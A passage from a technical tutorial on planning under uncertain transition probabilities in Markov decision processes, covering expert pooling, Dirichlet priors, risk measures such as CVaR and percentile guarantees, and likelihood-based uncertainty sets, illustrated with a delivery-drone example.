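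Experts still do better than laypeople. In *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, 93 experts gave 75% intervals for four outcomes, so a well-calibrated person's intervals would contain three of the outcomes on average. The median expert's intervals contained two, and the median layperson's contained none.

Experts also differ in accuracy by more than luck can explain. Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times, which removes any lasting differences in skill. The real panel's average accuracy beat 95% of its shuffled versions in 20 of the 49 panels, when only two or three would be expected if no such differences existed. However, Cooke writes in the magazine Resources that forecasting skill does not correlate with citations or status.

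These tests mostly concern quantities such as the number of contaminated meat samples, and they don't show how well experts judge the probability of a rare scenario. If one forecaster puts the daily chance of a storm at 0.5% and another puts it at 1.5%, they expect an average of 0.5 and 1.5 storms in a hundred days, so ten calibration questions cannot show which forecaster is more accurate.

### Pooling opinions

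Suppose these two forecasters give calm, wind and storm the probabilities (0.95, 0.045, 0.005) and (0.85, 0.135, 0.015). The linear pool takes a weighted average:

μ(P) = Σₖ wₖ μₖ(P)

Here μₖ(P) is expert k's probability for transition function P, and the weights wₖ add up to 1. With equal weights, the result is (0.90, 0.09, 0.01), which is the drone's prior. The logarithmic pool instead raises each expert's probability to the power of that expert's weight, multiplies the results, and rescales the products to add up to 1. For two equally weighted experts, this means taking the square root of the product of their probabilities and then rescaling, which gives about (0.912, 0.079, 0.009).

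The difference hardly matters for this drone, because no weighting of the two forecasters brings the chance of a storm close to the roughly 10% at which the long route becomes better on average. It would matter under a rule that drops every model with a prior below 1%, because only the linear pool would keep the storm model.

The two pools give very different results when experts disagree by orders of magnitude. If one forecaster puts the chance of a storm at 30% and the other at 0.1%, the linear pool gives 15% and the logarithmic pool 2%, so the route that is best on average for the drone depends on the choice of pool. If either expert gives the storm a probability of zero, the logarithmic pool does too. This is a strong reason for a planner who worries about rare disasters to prefer the linear pool.

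The logarithmic pool has the advantage that the order of pooling and updating does not matter. Suppose a barometer reading is ten times as likely before a storm as otherwise. With the 30% and 0.1% forecasters, the logarithmic pool gives a 17% chance of a storm whether the planner pools or updates first. The linear pool gives 64% if she pools first and 41% if she updates each forecast first and then averages. With the linear pool, pooling first is better if she thinks one forecaster is right but doesn't know which, because the update then also shifts weight towards the forecaster who predicted the reading better.

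When the prior is over a continuous parameter, the planner should average the experts' probabilities, not their percentiles. Cooke and colleagues give the example of two experts whose 90% intervals are 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Averaging the endpoints gives 5 to 6, a narrow range that both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging the probabilities, known as linear pooling, keeps substantial probability on both experts' intervals. It also gives more accurate single estimates. Across the panels, errors from averaging the experts' medians were typically 1.46 times as large as those from the median of an equally weighted linear pool, and 1.65 times as large as those from the median of a performance-weighted pool. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, advises against combining point estimates at all.

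Studies disagree on how much performance weights improve on equal weights. Cooke and colleagues set the weights on 80% of the calibration questions and tested them on the rest, and the performance-weighted pool beat the equally weighted one in 42 of 49 studies. Its distributions were narrower but somewhat less accurate. But *Aggregating predictions from experts* (2019), a review of the wider literature, found that more advanced methods improved only marginally on equal weights. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) tested a Bayesian method on 45 older studies from Cooke's university, where it beat both equal and performance weights more often than not.

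The accuracy score is also less reliable when the calibration questions are related, as they would be if they all came from one stormy winter. An expert who misjudges that winter misses many questions at once and looks worse than she is. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) shows by simulation that the usual score then penalises well-calibrated experts too heavily. In panels of eight simulated experts, optimising the weights gave almost all the weight to one or two experts, whether or not the score was corrected. For a planner with few calibration questions, equal weights in a linear pool are a reasonable default.

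### Updating a Dirichlet prior with data

In an example from Petrik and Russell, an action taken in one state leads to one of three next states, with true probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. The planner starts with a Dirichlet(1, 1, 1) prior, under which every possible list of three probabilities is equally plausible. She then observes three transitions to the first state, two to the second and five to the third. Adding these counts to the prior's parameters gives the posterior, Dirichlet(4, 3, 6).

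The posterior mean for next state i is

(αᵢ + nᵢ) / (α₀ + N)

where αᵢ is the prior parameter, nᵢ the count, α₀ the sum of the parameters and N the number of observations. Here the means are 4/13, 3/13 and 6/13, or about 0.31, 0.23 and 0.46. The prior counts as three observations against ten real ones, so it pulls the estimate only slightly towards equal thirds.

Suppose an expert expects probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the planner treats this opinion as worth 50 observations. The prior is then Dirichlet(30, 10, 10). Observed counts of 3, 2 and 5 give a posterior of Dirichlet(33, 12, 15), with means of 0.55, 0.20 and 0.25. The third state's true probability is 0.5, more than four standard deviations above its posterior mean, so an uncertainty set built around this posterior would very probably exclude the true probabilities. The prior's influence shrinks as data accumulate, and after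 1,000 observations in the same proportions, the means are 0.31, 0.20 and 0.49.

The planner can use the width of an expert's interval to work out how many observations her opinion is worth. A prior worth 50 observations corresponds to a 90% interval of about 0.11 to 0.30 for the third state. Most experts are overconfident, so widening the interval first is sensible. The width is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of observations, so if an expert's intervals are usually half as wide as they should be, her opinion is worth about 12 observations instead of 50. The posterior means are then 0.46, 0.20 and 0.34, which are much closer to the true probabilities.

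A prior that looks uninformative can also be strong. With 100 possible next states, a Dirichlet with every parameter equal to 1 carries as much weight as 100 observations. If the first ten transitions all lead to the same state, that state's estimated probability is only 11/110, or 0.10. Smaller parameters weaken the prior, as does leaving out next states that are physically impossible to reach.

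### Using data from one transition to learn about others

If the planner knows how the transition probabilities depend on shared parameters, she can learn much more from the same data. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026), in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, describe a rover on Mars that receives commands over two unreliable satellite channels. The probability of successful communication at each position is v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂. The planner knows the coefficients v₁ and v₂ for every position, but not the channel reliabilities θ₁ and θ₂. The method uses confidence intervals instead of a prior and works as follows:

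1. Combine the counts of all transitions whose probabilities have exactly the same formula.
2. Compute a confidence interval for each formula.
3. Keep only the values of θ₁ and θ₂ that satisfy all the intervals at once.
4. Work out the range of each formula over the remaining values, and plan against the worst case within these ranges.

An invented example shows what the third and fourth steps add. Suppose the success probability is 0.8θ₁ + 0.2θ₂ at position A, where the data put it between 0.70 and 0.74, and 0.2θ₁ + 0.8θ₂ at position B, where the data put it between 0.58 and 0.62. The rover has never visited position C, where the probability is 0.5θ₁ + 0.5θ₂. This is the average of the probabilities at A and B, so it must lie between 0.64 and 0.68. A planner who treats the positions separately can only say that it is between 0 and 1.

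Schnitzer and colleagues compared the full method with the first two steps alone, giving both the same 100,000 simulated runs and a confidence level of 99.9%. They measured how tightly each could bound the value of the policy that is truly optimal:

| Test problem | States | First two steps only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft (smallest version) | 5,463 | 0.670 to 0.814 | 0.719 to 0.767 |
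| Betting game (largest) | 93,825 | 17.5 to 263 | 56.5 to 65.5 |
| Engagement (largest) | 19,994 | 39.1 to 45.4 | 41.3 to 43.8 |
| Mars rover (largest) | 1,749,083 | 0 to 0.877 | 0.599 to 0.635 |

On the rover problem, the simpler method could not guarantee any chance of success. The full method guaranteed a success probability of about 0.6 and took only 6% longer to run. When the planner learned and replanned during the task, the tightest version of the method needed up to ten times fewer runs to reach the same guarantee.

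The method has to solve two optimisation problems for each distinct formula, and it timed out after two hours on a problem with 185,209 distinct formulas. A faster version, which finds a range for each parameter separately, solved that problem in 11 minutes and narrowed the bounds from 13–110 to 25.4–31.7, but elsewhere it did far worse than the simple intervals. None of the tested versions removes rectangularity, because nature can still choose different values of θ₁ and θ₂ at each position, as long as they all fit the data.

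Sometimes no parameter values satisfy all the intervals. If the formulas are right, this happens with probability at most 0.1% at the confidence level used in the tests, so such a conflict is strong evidence that the formulas are wrong. In the invented example, an interval of 0.72 to 0.78 at position C would create a conflict, which separate intervals would never reveal. Schnitzer and colleagues suggest falling back on the separate intervals when this happens, since these do not depend on how the formulas combine.

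The same structure works with a prior over θ₁ and θ₂. The planner multiplies the prior density at each pair of values by the probability, under that pair, of the data from all positions. The posterior often has no simple formula, but she can then work with samples from it.

### Common faults

Giving a possible model zero prior probability is a mistake because updating multiplies probabilities, so the model stays at zero whatever the data show. Treating any transition missing from the data as impossible can lead to the same mistake. Petrik and Russell did this in one of their comparisons to make the sets built without a prior less cautious. After 100 flights without a lost drone, this rule would treat a loss as impossible, even though a drone with a 2% chance of loss per flight has a 13% chance of such a record. A uniform prior would put the probability of a loss at about 1%. The planner should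 rule out a transition only for physical reasons.

**False independence.** Using separate priors for states that share a cause can make a plan look riskier or safer than it is. On the round trip, treating the winds on the two legs as independent would give a 25% probability to headwinds both ways, which is impossible. Making a plan look too safe is more dangerous. Suppose a drone flies ten legs due east, and the wind blows all day from either the east or the west, with equal probability. If it blows from the east, the whole trip succeeds with probability 0.8¹⁰, or 0.11. A planner who treats the legs as independent expects headwinds and tailwinds to roughly balance, and calculates a 90% probability that the success rate will be at least 0.20, when the true probability is only 50%.

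**Counting the same evidence twice.** If two forecasters have studied the same 50 flights, their agreement is worth 50 observations, not 100. Shared training and reading have a similar effect. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, looked at where the true values fell in experts' distributions across 40 panels, and found that these positions had an average correlation of 0.39 between experts. If ten experts' errors were equally large and had that correlation, averaging their estimates would reduce the error variance only as much as averaging two or three independent ones. A linear pool is fairly safe here because, unlike multiplying the opinions together as if they were independent evidence, it doesn't give a narrower distribution when another expert adds the same opinion.

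The planner can also double-count data herself. If an expert has seen the flight log before giving an opinion, updating the expert's prior with that log counts it twice. It is safer to ask the expert before she sees the log, or to update only with later flights. The planner should take the same care if she reuses the log's counts to set the size of the uncertainty set.

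## Choosing the guarantee the policy should meet

A prior over transition functions makes a policy's return a random quantity. The policy earns a different return R(π, P) under each transition function P, and the prior gives the probability of each result. The planner has to decide which feature of this distribution to make as large as possible. Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, write the problem as

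maximise ρ(R(π, P)) over the policies π, where P follows the prior.

Here ρ is a risk measure, a rule that reduces a random quantity to a single number. The worst case and the mean are risk measures, and several others lie between them. The fast methods that solve ordinary and robust MDPs don't work with most of them, so the choice of ρ affects how hard the policy is to compute as well as how cautious it is.

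### Five criteria

Write X for the return of a given policy when P follows the prior, or the posterior once data have come in.

The worst case is the lowest value of X that the prior treats as possible. This criterion is almost useless with a Dirichlet prior, because the prior and every posterior derived from it give some probability to the neighbourhood of every distribution over next states. Observations therefore never change the worst case.

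A policy's percentile guarantee is the largest y for which its return X satisfies Pr(X ≥ y) ≥ 1 − δ, where δ is the probability of failure that the planner accepts. If the prior is right, the true return falls below y with probability at most δ. Setting δ = 0 gives the worst case, and δ = 0.5 gives the median return (*Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs*, 2019). Delage and Mannor (2010) studied how to find the policy with the highest y in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*.

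Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average of X over its worst fraction f. A standard formula computes it without sorting the models:

CVaR = max over ξ of { ξ − E[max(ξ − X, 0)] / f }

The entropic risk measure weights each return exponentially:

ERM = −(1/c) log E[e^(−cX)]

The coefficient c > 0 sets the degree of caution. This measure ranks policies in the same order as the smooth formula of Klibanoff and colleagues with an exponential φ. The fifth criterion is the mean, E[X].

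CVaR and the entropic measure both run from the worst case to the mean. CVaR approaches the worst case as f goes to 0 and equals the mean at f = 1, while the entropic measure approaches the worst case as c grows and the mean as c goes to 0. For the drone, the criteria give these values:

| Criterion | Short route | Long route | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.30 | 0.80 | Long |
| 99% guarantee | 0.95 | 0.92 | Short |
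| CVaR, worst 5% | 0.82 | 0.896 | Long |
| CVaR, worst 20% | 0.9375 | 0.919 | Short |
| Entropic, c = 5 | 0.934 | 0.927 | Short |
| Entropic, c = 6 | 0.907 | 0.927 | Long |
| Mean | 0.9795 | 0.9278 | Short |

The 99% guarantee for the short route is 0.95 because calm and wind together have probability 0.99, and the route succeeds with probability at least 0.95 in both. The worst 5% of cases consists of the storm, which has probability 0.01, and wind cases with a total probability of 0.04. The short route's average success probability over these cases is (0.01 × 0.30 + 0.04 × 0.95)/0.05 = 0.82. At ξ = 0.95, the expected shortfall below ξ is 0.01 × 0.65 = 0.0065, so the formula also gives 0.95 − 0.0065/0.05 = 0.82.

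CVaR switches from the long route to the short one when f rises above about 14%. Van Oosten and Wang's rule, which caps how far a model's weight may rise, is equivalent to CVaR, because a cap of k times the prior probability gives CVaR over the worst 1/k. Their cap of 5 corresponds to the worst 20% and gives the short route, while their cap of 10 corresponds to the worst 10% and gives the long one.

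The entropic measure switches at the same c as the smooth formula, about 5.3. On the short route, the exponential weighting gives a storm, relative to calm weather, about 31 times the weight that its probability alone would give it when c = 5, and about 63 times when c = 6.

### What each criterion ignores

The worst case doesn't depend on probabilities, and the mean doesn't show how widely returns vary. For example, a route that had a 0.9795 probability of success in any weather would have the same mean as the short route, but without the short route's added risk in a storm.

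A percentile guarantee ignores how bad outcomes are below the percentile. If the short route never succeeded in a storm, its 99% guarantee would still be 0.95, but its CVaR over the worst 5% would fall from 0.82 to 0.76.

A percentile is also sensitive to small errors in the prior. If the chance of a storm is 1.1% instead of 1%, the short route's 99% guarantee drops from 0.95 to 0.30, and the planner switches routes. CVaR over the worst 5% drops only from 0.82 to about 0.81. Since forecasters cannot reliably tell a daily chance of 0.5% from one of 1.5%, a planner who uses a percentile should check whether the chosen percentile is close to such a drop.

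Percentiles can even penalise a planner for spreading her risks. Suppose a drone can fly through either of two valleys. Each valley has a 0.8% chance of a storm, and the two storms never occur together. A flight succeeds with probability 0.30 if there is a storm in its valley and 0.95 otherwise. Sending every drone through one valley has a 99% guarantee of 0.95, because the chance of a storm there is below 1%. If the planner sends half the drones through each valley, there is a 1.6% chance that a storm in one of them cuts the overall success rate to 0.625, so the guarantee falls to 0.625. But splitting the drones also prevents the worse result of 0.30, so CVaR over the worst 1% rises from 0.43 to 0.625.

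CVaR also misses some differences between policies, because it averages the results within the tail and leaves out everything outside it. A tail average of 0.82 may mean that every model in the tail gives 0.82, or that one gives 0.30 and the rest give 0.95. Two policies with the same worst 5% of cases have the same CVaR, even if one does far better in the other 95%. Some planners therefore maximise a weighted average of the mean and CVaR.

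The entropic measure uses the whole distribution, but its coefficient is hard to interpret. A planner can explain "the worst 5% of cases" to a client much more easily than "c = 5". The right c also depends on the unit of reward. If each parcel is worth $100 and the planner counts in dollars, the switch comes at c = 0.053 instead of 5.3. With c held fixed, larger stakes therefore make the planner more cautious, as Hill recommends. Percentiles, CVaR, the worst case and the mean don't respond to the stakes in this way.

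All five guarantees can be applied to regret instead of return. Regret is how far a policy's return falls short of that of the best policy for the true transition function. *Worst-Case Bayesian CVaR Regret Bounds for Episodic Markov Decision Processes* (Bongole and Zamani, 2026) uses CVaR to judge learning algorithms by their total regret over many episodes, because CVaR can distinguish algorithms with similar average regret that behave very differently in rare bad cases.

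Using regret instead of return can change the decision. The short route has a regret of 0.50 in a storm and none otherwise. The long route has a regret of 0.06 in calm weather, 0.03 in wind and none in a storm. Over the worst 10% of cases, average regret is 0.05 for the short route and 0.06 for the long one, so the short route is better on this measure. The CVaR of the return over the worst 10% is 0.885 for the short route and 0.908 for the long one, which favours the long route. Return is the better basis if the operator must maintain a minimum level of service, and regret is better if others will judge her against what she could have achieved.

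CVaR of the return seems the best default for a planner who has a reasonably credible prior and worries about bad models. It accounts for how bad those models are, it changes gradually with the prior, and people can understand its one parameter. But a percentile is the right choice if a contract or regulator sets a minimum return and a permitted probability of missing it.

### Uncertainty about the model and chance within it

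In all these calculations, R(π, P) is already an average. Even if the planner knows that the weather is calm, one flight in a hundred on the short route fails by chance. This randomness is aleatoric uncertainty, while ignorance of the true transition function is epistemic uncertainty. Benyamine and colleagues average over the aleatoric uncertainty and apply the risk measure only to the epistemic uncertainty. Research on risk-averse MDPs, a separate field, assumes one known transition function and applies the risk measure to the total reward of a single run.

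The preferred route depends on which quantity the planner applies a risk measure to. For one parcel, the reward is 1 if it arrives and 0 if it is lost. Over all weathers, the short route loses the parcel with probability 0.0205 and the long route with probability 0.0722. In the worst 5% of single flights, the short route still delivers 59% of the time, because its losses don't fill the whole 5%, while the long route never delivers. So CVaR over the worst 5% favours the short route when applied to the outcome for one parcel, but the long route when applied to the success rate under an unknown transition function.

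A bad model affects every run at once, whereas bad luck mostly cancels out over many runs. If 1,000 parcels all fly in the same weather, a storm destroys about 700 of them if they take the short route and about 200 if they take the long one. An operator whose hospital depends on the whole day's supply has good reason to care about this difference. An operator with one parcel to send has less reason, because only its total probability of arrival matters, and that is higher on the short route. She could still prefer the long route if she distrusts the prior, which is the motive Klibanoff and colleagues describe.

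The same reasoning applies to how often the transition function changes. If each of the 1,000 parcels flies on a different day with independent weather, the good and bad days also average out. Caution about the transition function therefore matters most when the same unknown function applies to many runs.

### Where state-by-state planning works

Ordinary and robust MDPs are easy to solve because of dynamic programming, which works out the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. The obvious way to extend this to another risk measure is to put ρ inside the Bellman equation. For a fixed policy that takes action a in state s with probability π(s, a), this gives

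v(s) = ρ( Σₐ π(s, a) Σₛ′ P(s, a, s′) [r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′)] )

Benyamine and colleagues asked for which risk measures the policy's true score from each state, ρ applied to its whole return, solves this equation. They asked the same about the version that also maximises over policies. Their theorem makes three assumptions about ρ:

1. It depends only on the probability distribution of the return. Two policies whose returns have the same distribution get the same score.
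2. It is monotone, so a policy that does at least as well as another under every transition function never scores lower.
3. It doesn't give every policy the same score.

The equation must hold in every finite discounted MDP where the prior treats transition probabilities in different states as independent and the set of possible transition functions is convex. These conditions favour dynamic programming, since without them even robust MDPs can violate the equation.

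Only the worst case and the best case pass under static uncertainty, while the mean also passes under resampled uncertainty. Percentile guarantees, CVaR and the entropic measure fail in both settings. A second theorem replaces monotonicity with a form of continuity, meaning that a slight change in the distribution changes the score only slightly. The worst and best cases are not continuous, so only the mean passes, and only under resampled uncertainty. Using one risk measure in the objective and a different one in the equation does not help, because Benyamine and colleagues prove that the two must be the same.

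If a risk measure passes, a stationary policy is optimal and value iteration finds it. If it fails, value iteration may still converge without any sign of trouble, but to the wrong values. Value iteration converges for any monotone measure that rises by k when every return rises by k, because each update shrinks the gap between successive estimates by a factor of γ.

### A two-state example

The mean can fail under static uncertainty even with only two states and one action. Each step from the start state earns a reward of 1. The process then stays there with unknown probability x or moves to an end state that gives no reward. The prior for x is uniform between 0 and 1, and γ = 1/2.

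If x is fixed, the return from the start state is 1 + x/2 + x²/4 + …, which equals 1/(1 − x/2). Averaging this over the prior gives 2 log 2, or about 1.386. The Bellman equation that uses the mean of x is v = 1 + ½ × E[x] × v = 1 + v/4. Substituting 1.386 for v on the right-hand side gives about 1.347, so the true value does not solve the equation. Value iteration would converge to 4/3, or about 1.333.

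The equation is wrong because it leaves out the evidence that staying gives about x. A process that has already stayed once probably has a high x, so it is more likely to stay again. The chance of staying twice in a row is the average of x², which is 1/3. The equation uses ½ × ½ = 1/4. That would be right if x were redrawn at every step, so 4/3 is the correct value under resampling.

The worst case avoids this problem. The worst x is 0 at every step, whatever has happened so far, and v = 1 solves the equation exactly. The best case works the same way, with x = 1 and v = 2.

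Percentiles happen to work in this example because a higher x always means a higher return. They fail when a return depends on two or more independent unknowns. Suppose a drone flies two legs with independent winds. Each leg has a tailwind with probability 0.9 and a headwind otherwise. The chance of completing a leg is 0.99 with a tailwind and 0.80 with a headwind. Each leg therefore has a 90% guarantee of 0.99, and working backwards gives 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.98 for the trip. But the probability of a tailwind on both legs is only 0.81, so the true 90% guarantee is 0.792, the success rate with one headwind.

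Working backwards can also underestimate the guarantee. If a tailwind has probability 0.8, the 90% guarantee for each leg is 0.80, and working backwards gives 0.64. The true figure is again 0.792, because both legs have headwinds only 4% of the time. A percentile computed state by state can therefore be either too high or too low.

### Why only the extremes and the mean survive

Benyamine and colleagues begin their proof with a small MDP that has no choices. From the start, the process goes left with unknown probability Z and right with probability 1 − Z. The left branch has an uncertain return X and the right branch an uncertain return Y, and X, Y and Z are independent. The true score from the start is ρ(γ(ZX + (1 − Z)Y)). The Bellman equation scores the two branches separately first, giving ρ(γ(Zρ(X) + (1 − Z)ρ(Y))). If dynamic programming works, the two expressions must agree for every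 choice of X, Y and Z.

Fixing Z at a known number leads to two strong requirements. The measure must scale with the reward, so doubling every return doubles the score. It must also be additive, so the score of a sum of independent returns is the sum of their scores.

The entropic measure fails the first requirement because its risk aversion depends on the size of the stakes. CVaR fails the second because independent risks partly cancel out. Suppose two independent returns are each 0 with probability 0.1 and 1 otherwise. The CVaR of each return over the worst 10% of cases is 0. Their sum is 0 in the worst 1% of cases and 1 in the next 9%, so its CVaR is 0.9.

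Mu, Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2024) proved that every monotone, additive measure of this kind is a weighted average of entropic measures with different coefficients, including negative ones, which make a measure risk-seeking. A coefficient of 0 gives the mean, +∞ gives the worst case and −∞ gives the best case. Doubling the rewards has the same effect as doubling every coefficient, so a measure that scales with the rewards can put weight only on coefficients that doubling leaves unchanged, which are 0 and the two infinities. Such a measure is therefore a weighted average of the mean, the worst case and the best case.

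The test MDP then rules out mixtures, because when Y is 0, it implies that the score of a product of independent, non-negative returns is the product of their scores. For example, if a measure gives half its weight to the mean and half to the worst case, and X and Z are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, each scores 0.25, so XZ should score 0.0625. But XZ has a mean of 0.25 and a worst case of 0, so it scores 0.125. Similar calculations show that one of the three must have all the weight.

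The process never returns to a state whose transition is uncertain, so the argument applies to both static and resampled uncertainty. The two differ only when a process can return to a state, as in the two-state example. That example rules out the mean under static uncertainty.

The theorem explains why research on robust MDPs has produced so few alternatives that are equally easy to solve. But it rules out only one kind of algorithm, and it concerns risk measures that must work in every MDP of the class, so a particular problem may still be easy to solve.

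### How hard the problems are

Delage and Mannor proved that percentile optimisation is NP-hard for general uncertainty about the transition function. They also found easier cases, such as when the transition function is known and the uncertain rewards follow a joint normal distribution. A policy's return is then a weighted sum of the rewards, so it is normal too, and its percentile is its mean minus a fixed multiple of its standard deviation. Standard methods can maximise this. The same approach doesn't work for unknown transition probabilities, because they multiply together along a path.

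Part of the difficulty comes from the percentile itself. *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025) cites a 2007 proof that optimising value-at-risk, the financial name for a percentile guarantee, is NP-hard even for investment portfolios, where there are no later states to plan for. The rest comes from the number of possible policies, and replacing the percentile with something smoother doesn't remove it. With 100 states and four actions there are 4¹⁰⁰ stationary deterministic policies, and under static uncertainty the planner cannot optimise each state separately. *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) identifies this as the main obstacle, which remains even for the mean. Benyamine and colleagues credit Le Tallec with proving in 2007 that maximising the mean is NP-hard with just two equally likely transition functions.

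Benyamine and colleagues list the difficulty of CVaR and the entropic measure as unknown. However, Le Tallec's result implies that CVaR is hard with a general prior. If his two transition functions have a combined probability of f, and a third that leads straight to a jackpot has the remaining 1 − f, then the worst fraction f of cases consists of the original two under every policy. Maximising CVaR therefore means maximising their average. The prior in this argument links the transition probabilities in different states, so the argument does not settle the question for priors that treat states as independent.

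Such links also complicate the worst case. Grand-Clément shows that non-rectangular sets can be just as hard when one unknown distribution of the next state applies after every action in every state. In an example with two states and γ = 0.9, the best stationary policy guarantees −3.33. A policy that, after the first transition, always bets on the state the process moved to guarantees −2.66.

This difficulty disappears if the rewards don't depend on the next state. The distribution that is worst from one state is then worst from all of them, so a rectangular adversary gains nothing by choosing a distribution separately for each state, and robust value iteration gives the exact answer.

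Resampling makes the mean easy to maximise, but percentile optimisation stays NP-hard.

### Ways round the obstacles

A planner can add information to the state. In a risk-averse MDP with a known transition function, dynamic programming works for CVaR if each state also records the reward earned so far, because that total indicates whether the run is likely to end in the worst tail. If the objective is a percentile, the state can record the percentile the planner still has to meet. Benyamine and colleagues suggest looking for similar additions when the transition function itself is uncertain, but they do not construct one. Under static uncertainty, the planner would most obviously record the evidence about which transition function is true, but the number of possible records grows quickly.

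Another approach keeps the simple Bellman equation, but the result means something different. It uses a nested risk measure, which applies ρ afresh at every step. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines a policy's value this way, using the posterior and any coherent risk measure. A risk measure is coherent if it is monotone, shifts by the same amount when a constant is added to the rewards, scales with the rewards and never penalises diversification. CVaR is coherent, but percentiles are not. *Evolving Robustness--Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) uses a percentile instead, with an independent Dirichlet distribution for each state-action pair, and solves a corresponding Bellman equation.

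Nested measures are easy to compute, but they do not give the percentile or CVaR of the policy's return. In the two-leg example with a 0.9 chance of a tailwind on each leg, nesting the 90% guarantee gives 0.98, but the true figure is 0.792. Nesting CVaR over the worst 10% gives 0.64 because it assumes a headwind on both legs, but the true CVaR is about 0.78. A planner can use a nested measure to find a policy, but she should not quote its value as a guarantee.

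Gradient methods optimize the original objective. They start with some policy, estimate how small changes in its action probabilities would affect its score, and adjust the probabilities to improve it. *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (2025) applies a coherent risk measure over the posterior to a loss that depends on how often the policy visits each state and takes each action. The loss can itself express caution about chance, so this approach can treat both chance and uncertainty about the transition function. However, a gradient method may stop at a policy that is only locally best. It also usually searches stationary policies, although the best policy under static uncertainty may need to remember the past.

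With enough data, the planner can use a simpler approximation. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, describes one by Delage and Mannor that maximises a second-order estimate of the mean return, which accounts for the uncertainty in each transition probability. Its policy falls short of the best percentile guarantee by an amount of order 1/√(δN), where N is the number of observations of the least-observed state-action pair. The method works because plenty of data narrows the posterior, which brings the percentile close to the mean. Strict guarantees need a lot of data, however. With δ = 0.01, an N of 100 gives a bound of order 1, and reducing this to 0.1 takes 10,000 observations of every pair.

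The most common way to optimize a percentile is to solve a robust MDP instead, with an uncertainty set that contains the true transition function with probability 1 − δ. The resulting guarantee is usually lower than the best one available, by an amount that depends on the set's shape.

Scoring a given policy is much easier than finding the best one. A planner can compute a stationary policy's return under any one transition function by solving one set of linear equations. She can therefore draw 1,000 transition functions from the posterior, compute the return under each, sort the results and read off any of the five criteria. She can then compare candidate policies by the criterion she cares about, whichever method produced them. The estimates are least reliable far in the tail, since only about ten of the 1,000 returns lie below the 99% guarantee.

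## Restricting the uncertainty set by likelihood

To build an uncertainty set for a percentile guarantee, the planner discards the least plausible transition functions. The prior, or the posterior once there are data, determines which ones stay:

1. Choose an acceptable probability of failure δ, such as 1%.
2. Find a set U that holds at least 1 − δ of the posterior probability. With a finite list, the planner can rank the models by posterior probability and keep them from the top until the total reaches 1 − δ.
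3. Solve the robust MDP over U.

Such a set is called a credible region. For the drone, calm and wind have a combined probability of 0.99, so they form a 99% credible region. With the storm excluded, the short route is again better, by 0.95 to 0.92.

### Why the worst case is a valid guarantee

Take any policy π, and let m(π) be its lowest return over U. Whenever the true transition function P lies in U, the return R(π, P) is at least m(π). Therefore

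Pr(R(π, P) ≥ m(π)) ≥ Pr(P ∈ U) ≥ 1 − δ.

The percentile guarantee is the largest value that the return reaches with probability at least 1 − δ, so m(π) cannot exceed it. The worst case over a 99% set is therefore a lower bound on the 99% guarantee.

The argument holds for all policies at once, including the robust policy, even though the planner chooses that policy using U. It also holds for a set of any shape. But the bound can be loose, because a policy may return more than m(π) under many of the transition functions outside U. In the drone example the bound is exact, because both routes do worse in the excluded storm than in wind.

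Setting a total probability for the set also avoids most of the trouble with a cut-off on each model's probability. If a forecaster divides a 20% chance of a storm into twenty equally likely kinds, as in the earlier example, each kind has a 1% chance, so a 99% credible region can leave out only one of them.

### Likelihood regions

A planner who has only transition counts can rank transition functions by how well they fit. Let n(s, a, s′) be the number of times that action a led from state s to state s′. The log-likelihood of a transition function is

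ℓ(P) = Σ n(s, a, s′) log P(s, a, s′),

summed over all states, actions and next states. The observed frequencies give the highest value, ℓₘₐₓ. A likelihood region keeps every P with ℓ(P) ≥ ℓₘₐₓ − c, where c is the largest drop in log-likelihood that the planner tolerates.

Nilim, El Ghaoui and Duong, in *Robust Dynamic Routing of Aircraft under Uncertainty*, use a likelihood region to route aircraft around storms. Forecasts at the time had a false alarm rate of 0.75 and detected only 28% of storms, so treating every forecast storm as a closed area wasted a lot of usable airspace. Their model instead gives each area a probability of turning stormy or clear in the next 15 minutes. They estimate these probabilities by counting past changes in the weather, then plan against the worst case in the likelihood region.

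They choose c using a large-sample approximation. With plentiful data, twice the drop in log-likelihood from its maximum to its value at the true transition function roughly follows a chi-squared distribution, with one degree of freedom for each probability that can vary freely. For a 95% region, c is therefore half of that distribution's 95th percentile. With three possible next states, there are two free probabilities, and c for a 1 − δ region is exactly −log δ. A 90% region then contains every distribution that gives the data at least a tenth of the probability that the best-fitting one does, which is Epstein and Schneider's test with α = 0.1.

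The likelihood region does not use expert opinion, but Nilim and El Ghaoui's *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* gives a variant that does. This variant starts from the maximum a posteriori estimate, the transition function with the highest posterior density. With a Dirichlet prior, the planner adds α − 1 to each count, where α is the prior parameter for that next state, and then builds the region as before. A uniform prior has every α equal to 1, so it leaves the region unchanged. The earlier expert prior of Dirichlet(30, 10, 10) changes counts of 3, 2 and 5 to 32, 11 and 14, which moves the centre of the region from (0.30, 0.20, 0.50) to (0.56, 0.19, 0.25).

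The variant fails for some weak priors. If α is below 1 and a transition is missing from the data, the adjusted count is negative. The posterior density then grows without limit as the probability of that transition approaches zero, so it has no maximum to measure from. Small values of α are often sensible when there are many possible next states, and a planner who uses them needs another way to construct the uncertainty set.

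### Relative-entropy balls

Relative entropy, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another:

D(f‖p) = Σⱼ fⱼ log(fⱼ / pⱼ)

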